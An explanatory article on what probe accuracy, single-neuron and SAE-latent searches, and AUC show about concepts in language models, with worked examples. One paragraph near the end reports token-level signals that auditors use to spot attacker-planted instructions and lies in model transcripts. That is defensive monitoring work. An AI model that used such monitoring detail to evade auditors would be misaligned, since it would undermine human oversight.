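# What probe accuracy shows about interpretable concepts in language models

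## What is a probe, and which claims is its accuracy used to support?

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It computes many intermediate values to make that prediction, and no engineer assigns them meanings beforehand. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on those values to predict some property of the text, such as whether it is in French. When the probe is accurate, researchers usually conclude that the model "represents" or "encodes" French. Those words cover several different claims, and an accurate probe supports some of them much better than others.

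### Tokens, layers and units

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) notes that "Harvard" is one token when it follows a space, but splits into "Har" and "vard" when it doesn't. The model then turns each token into a vector, or list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Llama-3-8B, a mid-sized open model from Meta, has 32 layers and uses vectors of 4,096 numbers.

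Most current language models are transformers, in which each layer has two steps. An attention step moves information between token positions, so that one token's vector can reflect the tokens before it. Then a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, transforms each token's vector separately. Each step adds an update to the vector instead of replacing it, so the vector after layer 10 is the starting vector plus every update from layers 1 to 10. This running sum is the residual stream, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the channel through which the parts of a transformer exchange information. An activation is the list of numbers that the model computes at a given layer and token, whether in the residual stream or inside a layer.

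The MLP temporarily expands the vector into a much longer list of numbers, called neurons, and applies a simple function to each one separately (in the original transformer, the function replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged). Because the function acts on each neuron separately, an individual neuron may be meaningful by itself. Nothing singles out the individual coordinates of the residual stream in this way, so a property may just as well correspond to a direction that combines thousands of them.

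Many neurons disappoint the hope and respond to several unrelated properties. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) cuts up an activation differently. It is a separate network that learns, without labels, to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In the notation of Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, an activation x goes in and the SAE computes

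f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here f has far more entries than x, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training pushes the reconstruction x̂ towards x while keeping most entries of f at zero. Each entry of f is an SAE latent, and people have to work out after training what it responds to, which may be nothing they can name. Neurons and SAE latents are both units, meaning single numbers that one can score against a concept. A concept is a property of text that people can recognise and label. Barez and colleagues also use the word for properties that humans have no name for, but nobody can collect labels for those.

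### How a linear probe works

Suppose a researcher has a few thousand labeled texts, half of them French. She runs them through the model and saves the activations at one layer. A text has many tokens, but the probe needs one vector per text, so she uses either the activation at the last token, which can carry information from all the earlier tokens through attention, or the average over all tokens. Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, tried both when they trained probes for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy.

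A linear probe multiplies each coordinate of that vector h by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant:

score = w·h + b

A logistic function then squeezes the score into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

For example, if an activation has only two coordinates, h = (1, 0.5), and a probe has w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5, the score is 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 1.0 and the probability is about 0.73. This is above the usual cut-off of 0.5, so the probe labels the text French. A text with h = (0.2, 0.9) scores 0.4 − 0.9 − 0.5 = −1.0, which gives a probability of about 0.27, so the probe labels it not French.

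Training finds the w and b that minimise a total penalty, to which each French text adds −ln p and each other text adds −ln(1 − p). The first text above adds 0.31 if it is French and 1.31 if it isn't. An optimiser adjusts w and b until the total stops falling. For a linear probe, any local minimum of this total is also a global minimum.

Geometrically, w is a direction, and the score measures how far the activation lies along it. Changing the activation at right angles to w does not affect the score. For example, adding (1, 2) to the first activation changes both coordinates but leaves the score at 1.0, because 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0. A whole-layer probe may put weight on every coordinate of the layer, while a single-unit probe uses only one unit.

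The model stays frozen while the probe is trained. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) compares probes to thermometers, which measure temperature at many places without changing it. If training on the labels also adjusted the model, its activations would soon separate French from English because of that training, and the probe's accuracy would not show whether the original model separated them.

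A probe must also be tested on texts it was not trained on. A probe on one layer of Llama-3-8B has 4,096 weights, and a linear classifier of that size can fit almost any labelling of 4,000 texts, even a random one. Accuracy on the training texts is therefore nearly meaningless. Abdelwahab and colleagues trained on 70% of their examples, validated on 10% and tested on the remaining 20%. Decodability is how well a probe predicts the labels on such held-out text, and it is always relative to a particular probe, layer and dataset.

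### Why researchers mostly keep the probe simple

A small neural network in place of the weighted sum would often score higher, but a powerful enough probe can compute the concept by itself. The layers can't add information about the input, so an unlimited probe could recover anything from the raw characters at least as well as from layer 20. Since the raw characters determine whether a text is French, such a probe's success would show nothing about the layer. Alain and Bengio illustrated the point by comparing a photograph of a lion with a dump of raw hexadecimal code. The code holds more information, but a person would recognize the danger quickly only from the photograph.

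A probe can compute a concept from simpler features in the layer. Suppose one coordinate is +1 when the first half of a text is in French and −1 when it is in English, and another coordinate does the same for the second half. A linear probe for the concept "this text switches language" can get at most three of the four combinations right. A probe that can multiply the two coordinates gets all four, since the product is −1 exactly when the halves differ. The layer encodes the language of each half, but the probe computes whether they differ, so its accuracy doesn't show that the layer itself represents language switching.

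*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) compared probes on ELMo, an early language model, by how much more accurate they were on real labels than on arbitrary ones. Linear probes and the closely related bilinear probes had the largest difference. But small neural networks were the most accurate at finding grammatical links between words, so ELMo encoded some information about sentence structure in a form that the simpler probes could not extract.

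Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021) credits Tiago Pimentel and co-workers with the opposing argument that anyone who wants to estimate how much information a layer holds should use the most complex probe available. That seems right for estimating information, but what the model has already worked out is a different question. Researchers still disagree about which kind of probe to use, so *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) reports results for both linear and neural-network probes.

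*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) gives a stronger justification for the habit of using linear probes. Two models with identical outputs can differ in their final-layer coordinates by a stretch, a rotation or a shift, and a sensible family of probes should be able to produce the same scores for both. Lee and Kondor proved that, among families with a limited number of adjustable weights, only polynomials up to some fixed degree have this property. Linear probes are degree 1. On a task about agreement between tokens, a form of degree-2 probe beat linear ones by 16.8 to 20.0 percentage points of AUC, a measure of how well a probe ranks positive examples above negative ones. A linear probe's failure is therefore weak evidence that a concept is absent, and Barez and colleagues list inferring absence from such a failure among the misuses of probing.

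The preference for linear probes rests on the hypothesis that models store many concepts as directions. Chris Olah argues in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that this hypothesis could still hold if some features need several dimensions, because a single property chosen in advance would still correspond to one direction as long as those features add and scale linearly. Barez and colleagues find good support for the view that some concepts are stored as directions, but many counterexamples to the claim that all are.

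### Where the method came from

Belinkov traces probing to 2015, when two groups trained classifiers on word embeddings (one fixed vector per word) to predict grammatical and semantic properties. In 2016, Xing Shi, Inkit Padhi and Kevin Knight asked what syntax a translation system had learned without having it built in. Alain and Bengio probed image classifiers the same year. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into a thousand classes, their probe's error fell at almost every step, from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block they measured.

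Many probing studies on language followed, and researchers later questioned what they had shown. Belinkov's 2022 survey in *Computational Linguistics* found that researchers took good accuracy as a sign of the "quality" of a representation, or of the "readability" of the information in it, often without defining either term. Some took a linear probe's success to reveal what the network itself uses. It is still easy to move from accuracy to such a claim. Abdelwahab and colleagues treat accuracies well above 50% as evidence that the model infers ambition or envy from the text. They used scrambled data and much smaller probes to check that the probe was not simply learning the concept on its own, but those checks do not test whether the model does anything with the concept.

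### Five claims about French

Suppose a linear probe on a middle layer separates French texts from other texts with 99% accuracy on held-out data. Someone who then says that the model represents French could mean any of five things.

The modest interpretation is that whether a text is French can be decoded from that layer. The experiment shows this directly, at least for texts like those in the test set, and that is enough for some purposes. For example, a company can use the probe to route French messages to French-speaking staff without needing to know why it works.

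A stronger claim is that training put the information there. Accuracy alone can't show this, because probes can also be accurate on networks with random weights. Alain and Bengio found that a probe's error on handwritten digits fell from 8% to 2% across the layers of an untrained network. In a simulation in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026), a linear readout could recover the hidden variables from about 100 features of an untrained network as well as it could from a trained one. A probe could also detect French in an untrained transformer, which still gives every token its own random vector. The average of those vectors over a text depends on how often "le", "est" and "pas" occur, which should help a lot in identifying French. Probe accuracy supports the claim about training only if the probe does clearly worse on an untrained copy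 of the model.

Accuracy is also used to support the claim that the score tracks French and not something that tends to come with it. Suppose most of the French texts in the dataset are about France. Let T be 1 for French texts and N be 1 for texts about France, with both 0 otherwise, and suppose a probe computes T + 0.5N, an example adapted from an argument in Klein's *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026). French texts score 1 or 1.5 and all others score 0 or 0.5, so the probe ranks every French text above all the others. But changing the subject of a French text from Paris to London lowers its score by half a point, though the language is the same. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) raises a similar worry about grammar, where a probe for nouns and verbs may be recognising particular words.

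Even without a confounding topic, "French" can refer to several features of a text. An average over a whole text cannot distinguish a response to French from a response to French nouns. The latents that *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) describes as specific to French seem to respond to word endings and basic function words in earlier layers, and to sentence structure and the flow of conversation in later ones.

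Another possible claim is that a single unit, or a handful of units, carries the concept. A whole-layer probe doesn't establish this, since its weights may be spread over thousands of coordinates. There is separate evidence for French. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that is active on French tokens and mostly inactive elsewhere, although it also responds to French names in text that is not French. Deng and colleagues compared each SAE latent's average activation in one language with its average in nine others, and for most languages a single latent stood well above the rest. However, their second-ranked latent for French was also one of the top two for Spanish in six layers of Gemma 2 2B, so a unit that seems to carry a concept may not be specific to it.

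The last claim is that the model uses the information, so that changing it inside the model changes the output as the concept would predict. Testing this requires an intervention. Gurnee and colleagues held a neuron that detects French at zero and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. In a model with 70 million parameters, the prediction error on French rose by 8% on average, while the error on other languages hardly rose. In a model with 6.9 billion parameters, the same intervention raised the error on French by 0.2%. So a neuron in a large model can be a good detector of French even if setting it to zero makes very little difference, perhaps because other neurons carry much the same information.

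## How are units that track a concept found?

To find their French neuron, Gurnee and colleagues ran each model on speeches in French and eight other languages, recorded the neurons' activations, and kept the neurons that best separated French from the rest. Researchers have since run much the same search on SAE latents.

The researcher labels some texts as positive or negative examples of a concept, runs the model on them and records the values of every unit. Each unit has one value per token, so she reduces these to a single value per text. She then scores each unit by how well that value predicts the label, and keeps the units with the highest scores. She tests these on texts not used in the search, because the best of half a million units will usually look better on the texts used to pick it than on new ones. The earlier steps all involve choices that can change which units score highest.

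Researchers can also start from a unit and look for what its strongest inputs have in common. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, call this "concept search" and use "neuron search" for methods that start from a concept. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, point out that the two searches can give different results. In their example, three SAE latents respond to tigers, but one also responds to cars. A search for tiger units can return that latent, but a researcher who started from the latent would not describe it as a tiger unit.

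### Choosing the negatives

A high score shows only that a unit separates the chosen positive examples from the chosen negative ones. Gurnee and colleagues illustrate this with a search for a neuron that responds to politicians. If the negatives are the names of other people, a neuron that responds to anything political will score as well as one that responds to politicians. If the negatives are random tokens, a neuron that responds to any person's name will score well, because few random tokens are part of a name.

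Adding random tokens to the names does not fix the first problem, since few random tokens are political either. The negatives also need political text that names nobody, such as "the Democratic Party":

| The unit responds to | Negatives: other people's names | Negatives: random tokens | Negatives: political text without names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians' names | separates | separates | separates |
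| Anything political | separates | mostly separates | fails |
| Any person's name | fails | mostly separates | separates |

Gurnee and colleagues used a dataset that contrasted politicians with actors, athletes, journalists, researchers and singers, so a neuron that responds to politics in general could have scored well on it. For some other concepts, they used a mix of negatives. To find neurons that respond to the numerator of a fraction, for example, they drew half the negatives from denominators and half from random tokens.

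Random negatives also make it hard to notice when a neuron responds to something rare other than the concept. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that almost perfectly distinguished the titles of scientific papers from random tokens outside those titles. But in the raw text, less than half of its activations were on paper titles, and the rest were on section titles.

For example, suppose that one token in 1,000 belongs to a paper title, two in 1,000 belong to section titles, and a neuron is active only on these two kinds of token. A test with 1,000 paper-title tokens and 1,000 random other tokens will contain about two section-title tokens, so more than 99% of the neuron's activations in the test will be on paper titles, compared with only a third in running text.

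Carefully chosen negatives have the opposite weakness, since they can leave out unrelated text that also activates a neuron. To find neurons for "social security", Gurnee and colleagues used 2,000 snippets that ended in that phrase, 4,000 that ended in "social" and some other word, and 4,000 that ended in some other word and "security". Many neurons separated the positives from these negatives almost perfectly. On a much wider range of text, the same neurons responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases that weren't among the negatives. A good set of negatives therefore needs both near misses and a lot of ordinary text, which can include phrases the researcher wouldn't think of.

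### From many tokens to one value

The researcher can use a unit's value at the last token or its mean over all tokens, as with a whole-layer probe. She can also use its maximum.

For example, a French sentence might have ten tokens, including three nouns and a final full stop. One unit has the value 1 on every French token and 0 on every English token. Another has the value 4 on French nouns and 0 on everything else.

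| | Mean | Maximum | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| "French" unit | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| "French noun" unit | 1.2 | 4 | 0 |
| Either unit on English text | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the mean or the maximum, both units separate French from English perfectly, and the noun unit has the larger values. A search that pools over the document can't distinguish them and might well rank the noun unit first. Gurnee and colleagues used the mean to search for neurons that track the language of a text, and acknowledged this problem. They addressed it by recording, for each neuron they had found, the activation on every token. In the example above, the noun unit would be active on only three of the ten French tokens, which shows that it doesn't track the language itself.

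The last token separates the two units here only because the sentence ends in a full stop. It would not separate them if every French text in the dataset ended in a noun. A unit's value at the last token can depend heavily on which token that is. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT. One SAE latent separated the human texts from the ChatGPT texts with an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The ChatGPT texts ended in a full stop more often, and the human texts ended in a space more often.

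A unit's maximum activation across a text is useful when a concept shows up in only one part of the text, because an average would dilute it. When Kantamneni and colleagues switched from their SAE latents' activations on the last token to their maximum activations, the share of datasets on which the latents beat an ordinary whole-layer probe rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the maximum tends to grow with the length of the text. A unit that is active on a random 1% of tokens, whatever the text is about, will be active somewhere in 18% of texts of 20 tokens and in 63% of texts of 100 tokens. If the texts with the concept are longer than the texts without it, such a unit will seem to track the concept.

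### Scoring one unit

The simplest score is the difference of class means:

s = (mean value on positives) − (mean value on negatives)

Researchers usually rank units by the absolute value of their score, so that they also find units that are less active on positive examples. For example, Kantamneni and colleagues looked for a latent that indicated whether a historical figure was male, and the best one responded to references to women.

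Per-unit AUC is the probability that the unit has a higher value on a random positive than on a random negative, with ties counted as half. It depends only on the order of the values, whereas the difference of means also depends on their size. Mutual information measures how much the unit's value reduces uncertainty about the label:

I = H(label) − H(label | unit)

Here H is the entropy, which is 1 bit when half the texts are French and nothing else is known about them. If the unit's value determines whether a text is French, the mutual information is also 1 bit.

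These scores can disagree completely. Suppose that three units have the following values on four French texts and four others:

| Unit | French texts | Other texts | Difference of means | AUC | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2.5 | 0.625 | 0.14 bits |
| B | 1.2, 1.1, 1.0, 0.9 | 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 bit |
| C | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 2, 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 bit |

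Unit A has the largest difference of means because of a single text, although unit B separates the two groups perfectly. Unit C also determines the label, since only French texts have the value 1, but its difference of means is zero and its AUC is no better than chance. Of the three measures, only mutual information would find it. However, a linear probe couldn't use unit C by itself, since no single cut-off separates 1 from both 0 and 2.

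Average precision gives the most weight to the top of the ranking. The researcher sorts the texts from the highest value to the lowest, calculates the share of texts so far that are positive at each positive text, and averages these shares. If the order is French, French, French, other, other, other, other, French, the average precision is (1 + 1 + 1 + 4/8) / 4 = 0.88. If the order is other, French, French, French, French, other, other, other, it is (1/2 + 2/3 + 3/4 + 4/5) / 4 = 0.68. Both orders have an AUC of 0.75. Average precision suits a researcher who wants the strongest activations to be reliable and doesn't mind if the unit misses some positives.

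Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, used average precision to look for neurons that track the "Big Five" personality traits, such as extraversion. They had only 60 short statements from a personality questionnaire, and for each trait they kept the 1,000 neurons in Llama 3 with the highest scores. This rule returns 1,000 neurons whether or not any of them tracks the trait well, so a neuron's rank means little without its score. They also asked the model to name the trait and recorded the neurons' activations at the last token, so some of the neurons might track the answer the model is about to give rather than the trait the statement describes.

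F1 requires a cut-off above which the unit counts as active. Precision is the share of the active cases that are positive, recall is the share of the positives on which the unit is active, and

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The French noun unit from earlier has a precision of 1 on individual tokens and a recall of 0.3, so its F1 is 0.46. Gurnee and colleagues chose F1 as their main score because positives matter more than negatives in such a search. Precision and recall can also suggest what a unit tracks instead of the concept. A unit with high precision and low recall may track something narrower, as the noun unit does. One with low precision and high recall may track something broader, or several unrelated things. When Gurnee and colleagues searched for passive verbs in the largest model they studied, they found a high-recall neuron that was active on every passive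 verb, but also on neighbouring prepositions and some participles that describe a noun, a combination with no everyday name.

### Scoring units together

All the scores so far treat each unit separately. The weights of a whole-layer probe take the other units into account, and can be made to pick out a few of them by adding a penalty during training:

total = (prediction error) + λ (|w₁| + |w₂| + ... )

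An L1 penalty on the probe's weights pushes most of them to exactly zero, and the researcher keeps the units whose weights are not zero. A larger penalty strength, λ, leaves fewer units. The scale of the units affects which ones are kept, because a unit with large values needs only a small weight, so researchers commonly standardise the units' values first.

The L1 penalty can leave a unit with no weight even when it carries the same information as a unit that gets some. Suppose that two identical units need a combined weight of 2. The penalty is 2 whether the weight is all on one unit (2 + 0) or split equally (1 + 1), so the slightest advantage for one unit is enough to leave the other with none. With an L2 penalty, which adds up the squares of the weights, the penalties are 4 and 2, so the units share the weight. Sajjad and colleagues describe L1 as a way of finding a few specialised neurons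 and L2 as a way of finding groups that work together. Elastic net, which adds both penalties, is a compromise between them.

To control the number of units directly, Gurnee and colleagues trained k-sparse probes, which are linear classifiers with at most k non-zero weights. With k = 1, the probe is a cut-off on a single neuron. For larger k, it is hard to choose which neurons to use because there are so many combinations. A layer of the largest model they studied has 16,384 neurons, which makes about 134 million pairs and about 10²⁹ sets of eight. Taking the k neurons with the best individual scores is quick, but the second-best neuron may only repeat information that the best one already provides.

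They proposed two alternatives, adaptive thresholding and optimal sparse probing. Adaptive thresholding starts with a probe on many neurons, keeps the ones with the largest weights, trains a new probe on those, and repeats until few are left. They used this method to go from 256 neurons down to one in their experiments on model size. Optimal sparse probing uses a solver that searches for the best set of k neurons while tightening a bound on how well any such set could do. If the best set found reaches the bound, it is provably the best.

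To keep the computation manageable, Gurnee and colleagues gave the solver only the 50 neurons with the largest difference of means and stopped it after a minute, a limit it often reached for larger k. The result is therefore, at most, provably optimal among those 50 neurons and for the training data.

They then compared the methods by F1 on held-out text, averaged over all models and concepts at the best layer for each:

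| Method | F1 with one neuron | F1 with eight neurons | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Difference of means | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.886 | 32 |
| L1 weights | 0.818 | 0.906 | 8 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.902 | 53 |

For a single neuron, the difference of means does as well as any other method and takes a fraction of a second. With eight neurons, methods that consider neurons jointly score one or two points higher. The comparison is a little unfair to the slower methods, because every method chose from the 1,024 neurons with the largest difference of means in a layer, which would have excluded a neuron like unit C. The results still support Gurnee and colleagues' advice to find promising neurons and layers with a fast score, then use a slower method to refine and check the choice.

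### What the search found in Pythia

Gurnee and colleagues established this method for language models. They searched for more than 100 concepts in seven models of the Pythia family, which the research group EleutherAI trained on the same data in the same order. The models have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and about 12,000 to 524,000 neurons. The concepts came from ten collections, including parts of speech, programming languages, features of mathematical typesetting, and facts about people, such as their occupation.

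The clearest examples were context neurons, which are active on most tokens of a certain kind of text and on little else. These include the French neuron, one for the programming language Go, and one for documents from the US Patent Office. Many programming languages have the keyword "return", but the Go neuron is active on it only when the surrounding code is in Go. This suggests that context neurons help determine what an ambiguous token means. Most of them were in the middle layers.

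The neurons don't match human categories exactly. For example, many of the neurons for programming languages are inactive on comments in the code. All the language data came from the European Parliament, so the search could not distinguish a neuron for French from one for French parliamentary speeches. Gurnee and colleagues did take a random stretch of each document, to avoid opening remarks that might reveal the speaker's country. They think each neuron responds to a single thing, but stress that this is extremely hard to prove, because a neuron might also respond to something too rare to appear in a sample.

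The effect of model size on single neurons varied by concept. Only the larger models had good single neurons for facts about people and some kinds of context. Results for parts of speech were much the same at every size, and the smallest models had better single neurons for some simple properties of the text. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a large model may, for example, replace one neuron for words in capitals with several for abbreviations, shouting and constants in code. A search for a "capitals" neuron would then give a worse result on the larger model, even though that model makes finer distinctions.

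### The same search with SAE latents

Kantamneni and colleagues applied the method to SAE latents on 113 yes-or-no datasets, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. They mainly used Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, and SAEs with about 16,000 to 1 million latents. For each dataset, they ran the model on up to 1,024 training texts, took the activation at the last token in layer 20, and used the SAE to turn it into latents. They ranked the latents by the absolute difference between their mean values in the two classes and kept the top 16 or 128. Then they trained an L1-penalized probe on those, chose the penalty strength by AUC on validation data, and reported the AUC on a separate test set.

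To find the best single latent for a dataset, they took the 128 with the largest difference of means and trained a separate probe on each. This is sensible because the latent with the largest difference need not be the best classifier. Most latents are at zero on most texts, so a latent that is very active on a few positives can rank high, as unit A did. The probes can correct the order of these 128 latents, but they can't recover a latent that the first step excluded.

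### A good ranking is different from a good classifier

Researchers often judge a ranking of neurons by training a classifier on the top few and reporting its accuracy. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, showed that this accuracy also depends on how strong the classifier is, so it can be high for a bad ranking or low for a good one.

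They tested this on a multilingual version of BERT, a Google model from 2018 that represents text but isn't built to continue it. They looked for neurons that track grammatical attributes such as tense and gender in nine languages and three layers, which gave 156 combinations of attribute, language and layer. They ranked the neurons by the weights of a linear probe, by the difference between class means, and by a Gaussian method, which assumes that each neuron's values follow a bell curve. They also reversed each ranking, so that the worst neurons came first, and added a random ranking. Then they gave the top neurons from every ranking to both a linear and a Gaussian classifier.

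In almost half of the combinations, the proper rankings beat the random one, and the random one beat the reversed ones, as expected. In the others, the choice of classifier could matter more than the choice of neurons. Sometimes one classifier, whether Gaussian or linear, did better with random neurons, or even with those ranked worst, than the other did with those it ranked best. Antverg and Belinkov found that the Gaussian classifier tended to memorise which word went with which label, and that it failed when the neurons' activations did not follow a bell curve. Neither problem is related to the quality of the ranking. With only a few neurons, the linear classifier even did better using the Gaussian ranking than its own.

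The remedy is to compare rankings with the same classifier and to include a random ranking. In *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, Fan, Dalvi and colleagues classified parts of speech with neurons from BERT. With 30 neurons, accuracy was 92% when the neurons were chosen by difference of means and 81% when they were chosen at random. With 100 neurons, the figures were 96% and 92%, so almost any set of that size would have looked good. The problem is much smaller for a single-unit probe, because the classifier has very little to learn beyond a cut-off on one number.

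### Do different rules find the same units?

Fan and colleagues compared six ranking rules on three models similar to BERT and found that the best rules shared more than 60% of their top neurons. This agreement is reassuring, but it doesn't show that the neurons are the right ones, because several rules could share a bias.

Blicharz and Grunwald (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, report much less agreement. They looked for the units in BERT that best distinguish human writing from the output of six language models. The units are the 9,216 coordinates of the layers' outputs at a special token that BERT places at the start of a text. They selected units once with an L1 penalty and once by AUC, where they kept every unit with an AUC above 0.7 or below 0.3 that also passed a strict significance test. The number of units selected by both rules, divided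 by the number selected by at least one, was between 0.05 and 0.19, and they conclude that the two rules select largely different neurons.

However, this measure is bound to be low when one list is much longer than the other. If a list of 61 units lay entirely inside a list of 784, the overlap would still be only 0.08. The average sizes and overlaps that Blicharz and Grunwald report make it possible to estimate how many units the lists share:

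| Texts written by | Units chosen by AUC | Units chosen by L1 | Overlap | Units on both lists (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 491 | 74 | 0.127 | 64 |
| MPT | 784 | 61 | 0.054 | 43 |
| LLaMA | 308 | 64 | 0.139 | 45 |
| Mistral | 238 | 58 | 0.148 | 38 |
| GPT-2 | 86 | 85 | 0.096 | 15 |
| Cohere | 38 | 72 | 0.185 | 17 |

For GPT-4, MPT, LLaMA and Mistral, between about two thirds and six sevenths of the units selected with an L1 penalty are also selected by ranking units by AUC. The methods differ mostly in how many units they keep. This would be expected if many units carry similar information, because ranking by AUC keeps all of them, while an L1 penalty drops the ones that add little.

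For GPT-2 and Cohere, the lists do differ, possibly because a probe can use a unit that is useless by itself. Suppose one unit responds to both machine-written text and news articles, and another responds only to news articles. The second unit may have an AUC near 0.5, but subtracting it from the first leaves a cleaner signal, so an L1 probe can give it a large negative weight even though it does not detect machine-written text.

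The L1 lists were fairly stable. Blicharz and Grunwald repeated the selection 15 times for each language model with different splits of the data, and the average overlap between two lists was between 0.67 and 0.76. But a stable list can still leave out units that track the concept just as well as the ones on it. Gurnee and colleagues note that sparse probes generally have this problem, and that finding all the important neurons requires removing the ones already found and searching again.

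## What does a high AUC measure?

AUC, or "area under the curve", is commonly used to score probes and to rank single units. The curve covers every possible cut-off above which a text counts as positive, so AUC doesn't require choosing one. Kantamneni and colleagues used it on all 113 of their datasets for this reason.

### From cut-offs to pairs

Suppose that a unit has the values 5, 3 and 2 on three French texts and 4, 1 and 0 on three other texts. With a cut-off of 4.5, it picks out one French text and nothing else. Lowering the cut-off finds the remaining French texts but also lets in one of the others. The share of positives above the cut-off is the recall, and the share of negatives above it is the false-positive rate. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the cut-off falls:

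| Cut-off | False-positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 3.5 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 2.5 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 1.5 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2/3 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 1 | 1 |

Each negative adds a column of width 1/3 to the area under this curve, and the column's height is the share of positives that score above that negative. The height is 1/3 for the negative with the value 4 and 1 for each of the other two, so the area is (1/3 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 7/9, or about 0.78.

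Counting pairs gives the same number. The French text with the value 5 is above all three negatives, and the ones with 3 and 2 are each above two of them, so the French text has the higher value in 7 of the 9 pairs. In general,

AUC = P(positive > negative) + ½ P(positive = negative)

An AUC of 1 means that every positive example scores higher than every negative one. An AUC of 0.5 means that a random positive scores higher than a random negative as often as it scores lower, as if the scores were assigned at random. However, the best of many random directions can have an AUC well above 0.5.

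An AUC below 0.5 means the unit tends to have lower values on positives. Reversing the unit's sign turns an AUC of 0.2 into 0.8, so 0.2 is just as informative as 0.8. But the direction can depend on the data. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) looked for signals that take little compute and show which tokens an auditor should examine for a threat. One signal was how uncertain the model was about the next token. Its AUC was between 0.37 and 0.45 for instructions planted by an attacker, perhaps because these are fluent text that is easy to predict. In transcripts that included lies, its AUC was 0.61 and 0.70. A direction chosen on one of these datasets would therefore do worse than chance on the other.

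AUC also depends on which pairs of tokens are compared. Another of their signals measured disagreement among a model's attention heads. In one model, the signal's AUC for the transcripts with lies was 0.72 (after reversing the sign) when they compared tokens across all transcripts, but only 0.51 when they compared tokens within each transcript and averaged the results. The signal would therefore barely help an auditor decide where to look within a single transcript.

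### What AUC leaves out

AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so replacing the 5 in the example above with 500 doesn't change it. Converting the scores to probabilities with the logistic function doesn't change it either, because the function preserves their order. A probe that gives every French text a probability of 0.04 and every other text 0.03 has an AUC of 1, even though it would label no text as French at the usual cut-off of 0.5.

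A high AUC is not evidence that a probe is calibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. It also doesn't determine where to put the cut-off between the two classes. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) recommends a cut-off of 0.5 only when the classes are about equally common and the two kinds of error are about equally serious.

AUC also doesn't depend on the share of positives. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) illustrates this with two datasets that contain the same 100 positives. One has 100 negatives and the other has 1,900, with the same distribution of scores. Both have the same ROC curve, with an AUC of 0.934, because each axis is a share within one class. But average precision falls from 0.918 to 0.463, because 19 times as many negatives are mixed with the positives near the top of the ranking.

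### Why a good probe can be mostly wrong about a rare concept

The base rate is the share of positives in the text that someone will run the probe on. For many concepts, it is far below the 50% common in test sets.

To see how much this matters, suppose that a probe's scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for positives and one for negatives. If their averages are d standard deviations apart,

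AUC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. An AUC of 0.99 requires d = 3.29. A cut-off that only 1% of negatives exceed is 2.33 standard deviations above the negatives' average. That is 0.96 below the positives' average, so 83% of positives exceed it.

Now suppose that one document in 1,000 is positive. Out of a million documents, the probe flags about 832 of the 1,000 positives and 9,990 of the 999,000 negatives, so only about 8% of the flagged documents are positive. In a balanced test set, 99% of them would be. The same calculation for other values of AUC gives:

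| AUC | Recall at a 1% false-positive rate | Precision, half of documents positive | Precision, one in 1,000 positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 30% | 97% | 3% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 98% | 5% |
| 0.99 | 83% | 99% | 8% |
| 0.999 | 98% | 99% | 9% |

At this base rate and false-positive rate, even a probe that flagged every positive would have a precision of only 9%. A better ranking helps only if the cut-off also goes up. For half of the flagged documents to be positive, the probe with an AUC of 0.99 needs a cut-off that only one negative in 2,000 exceeds, and it then misses half of the positives. A test set with 1,000 negatives is too small to check this cut-off, because on average only 0.5 of them would exceed it.

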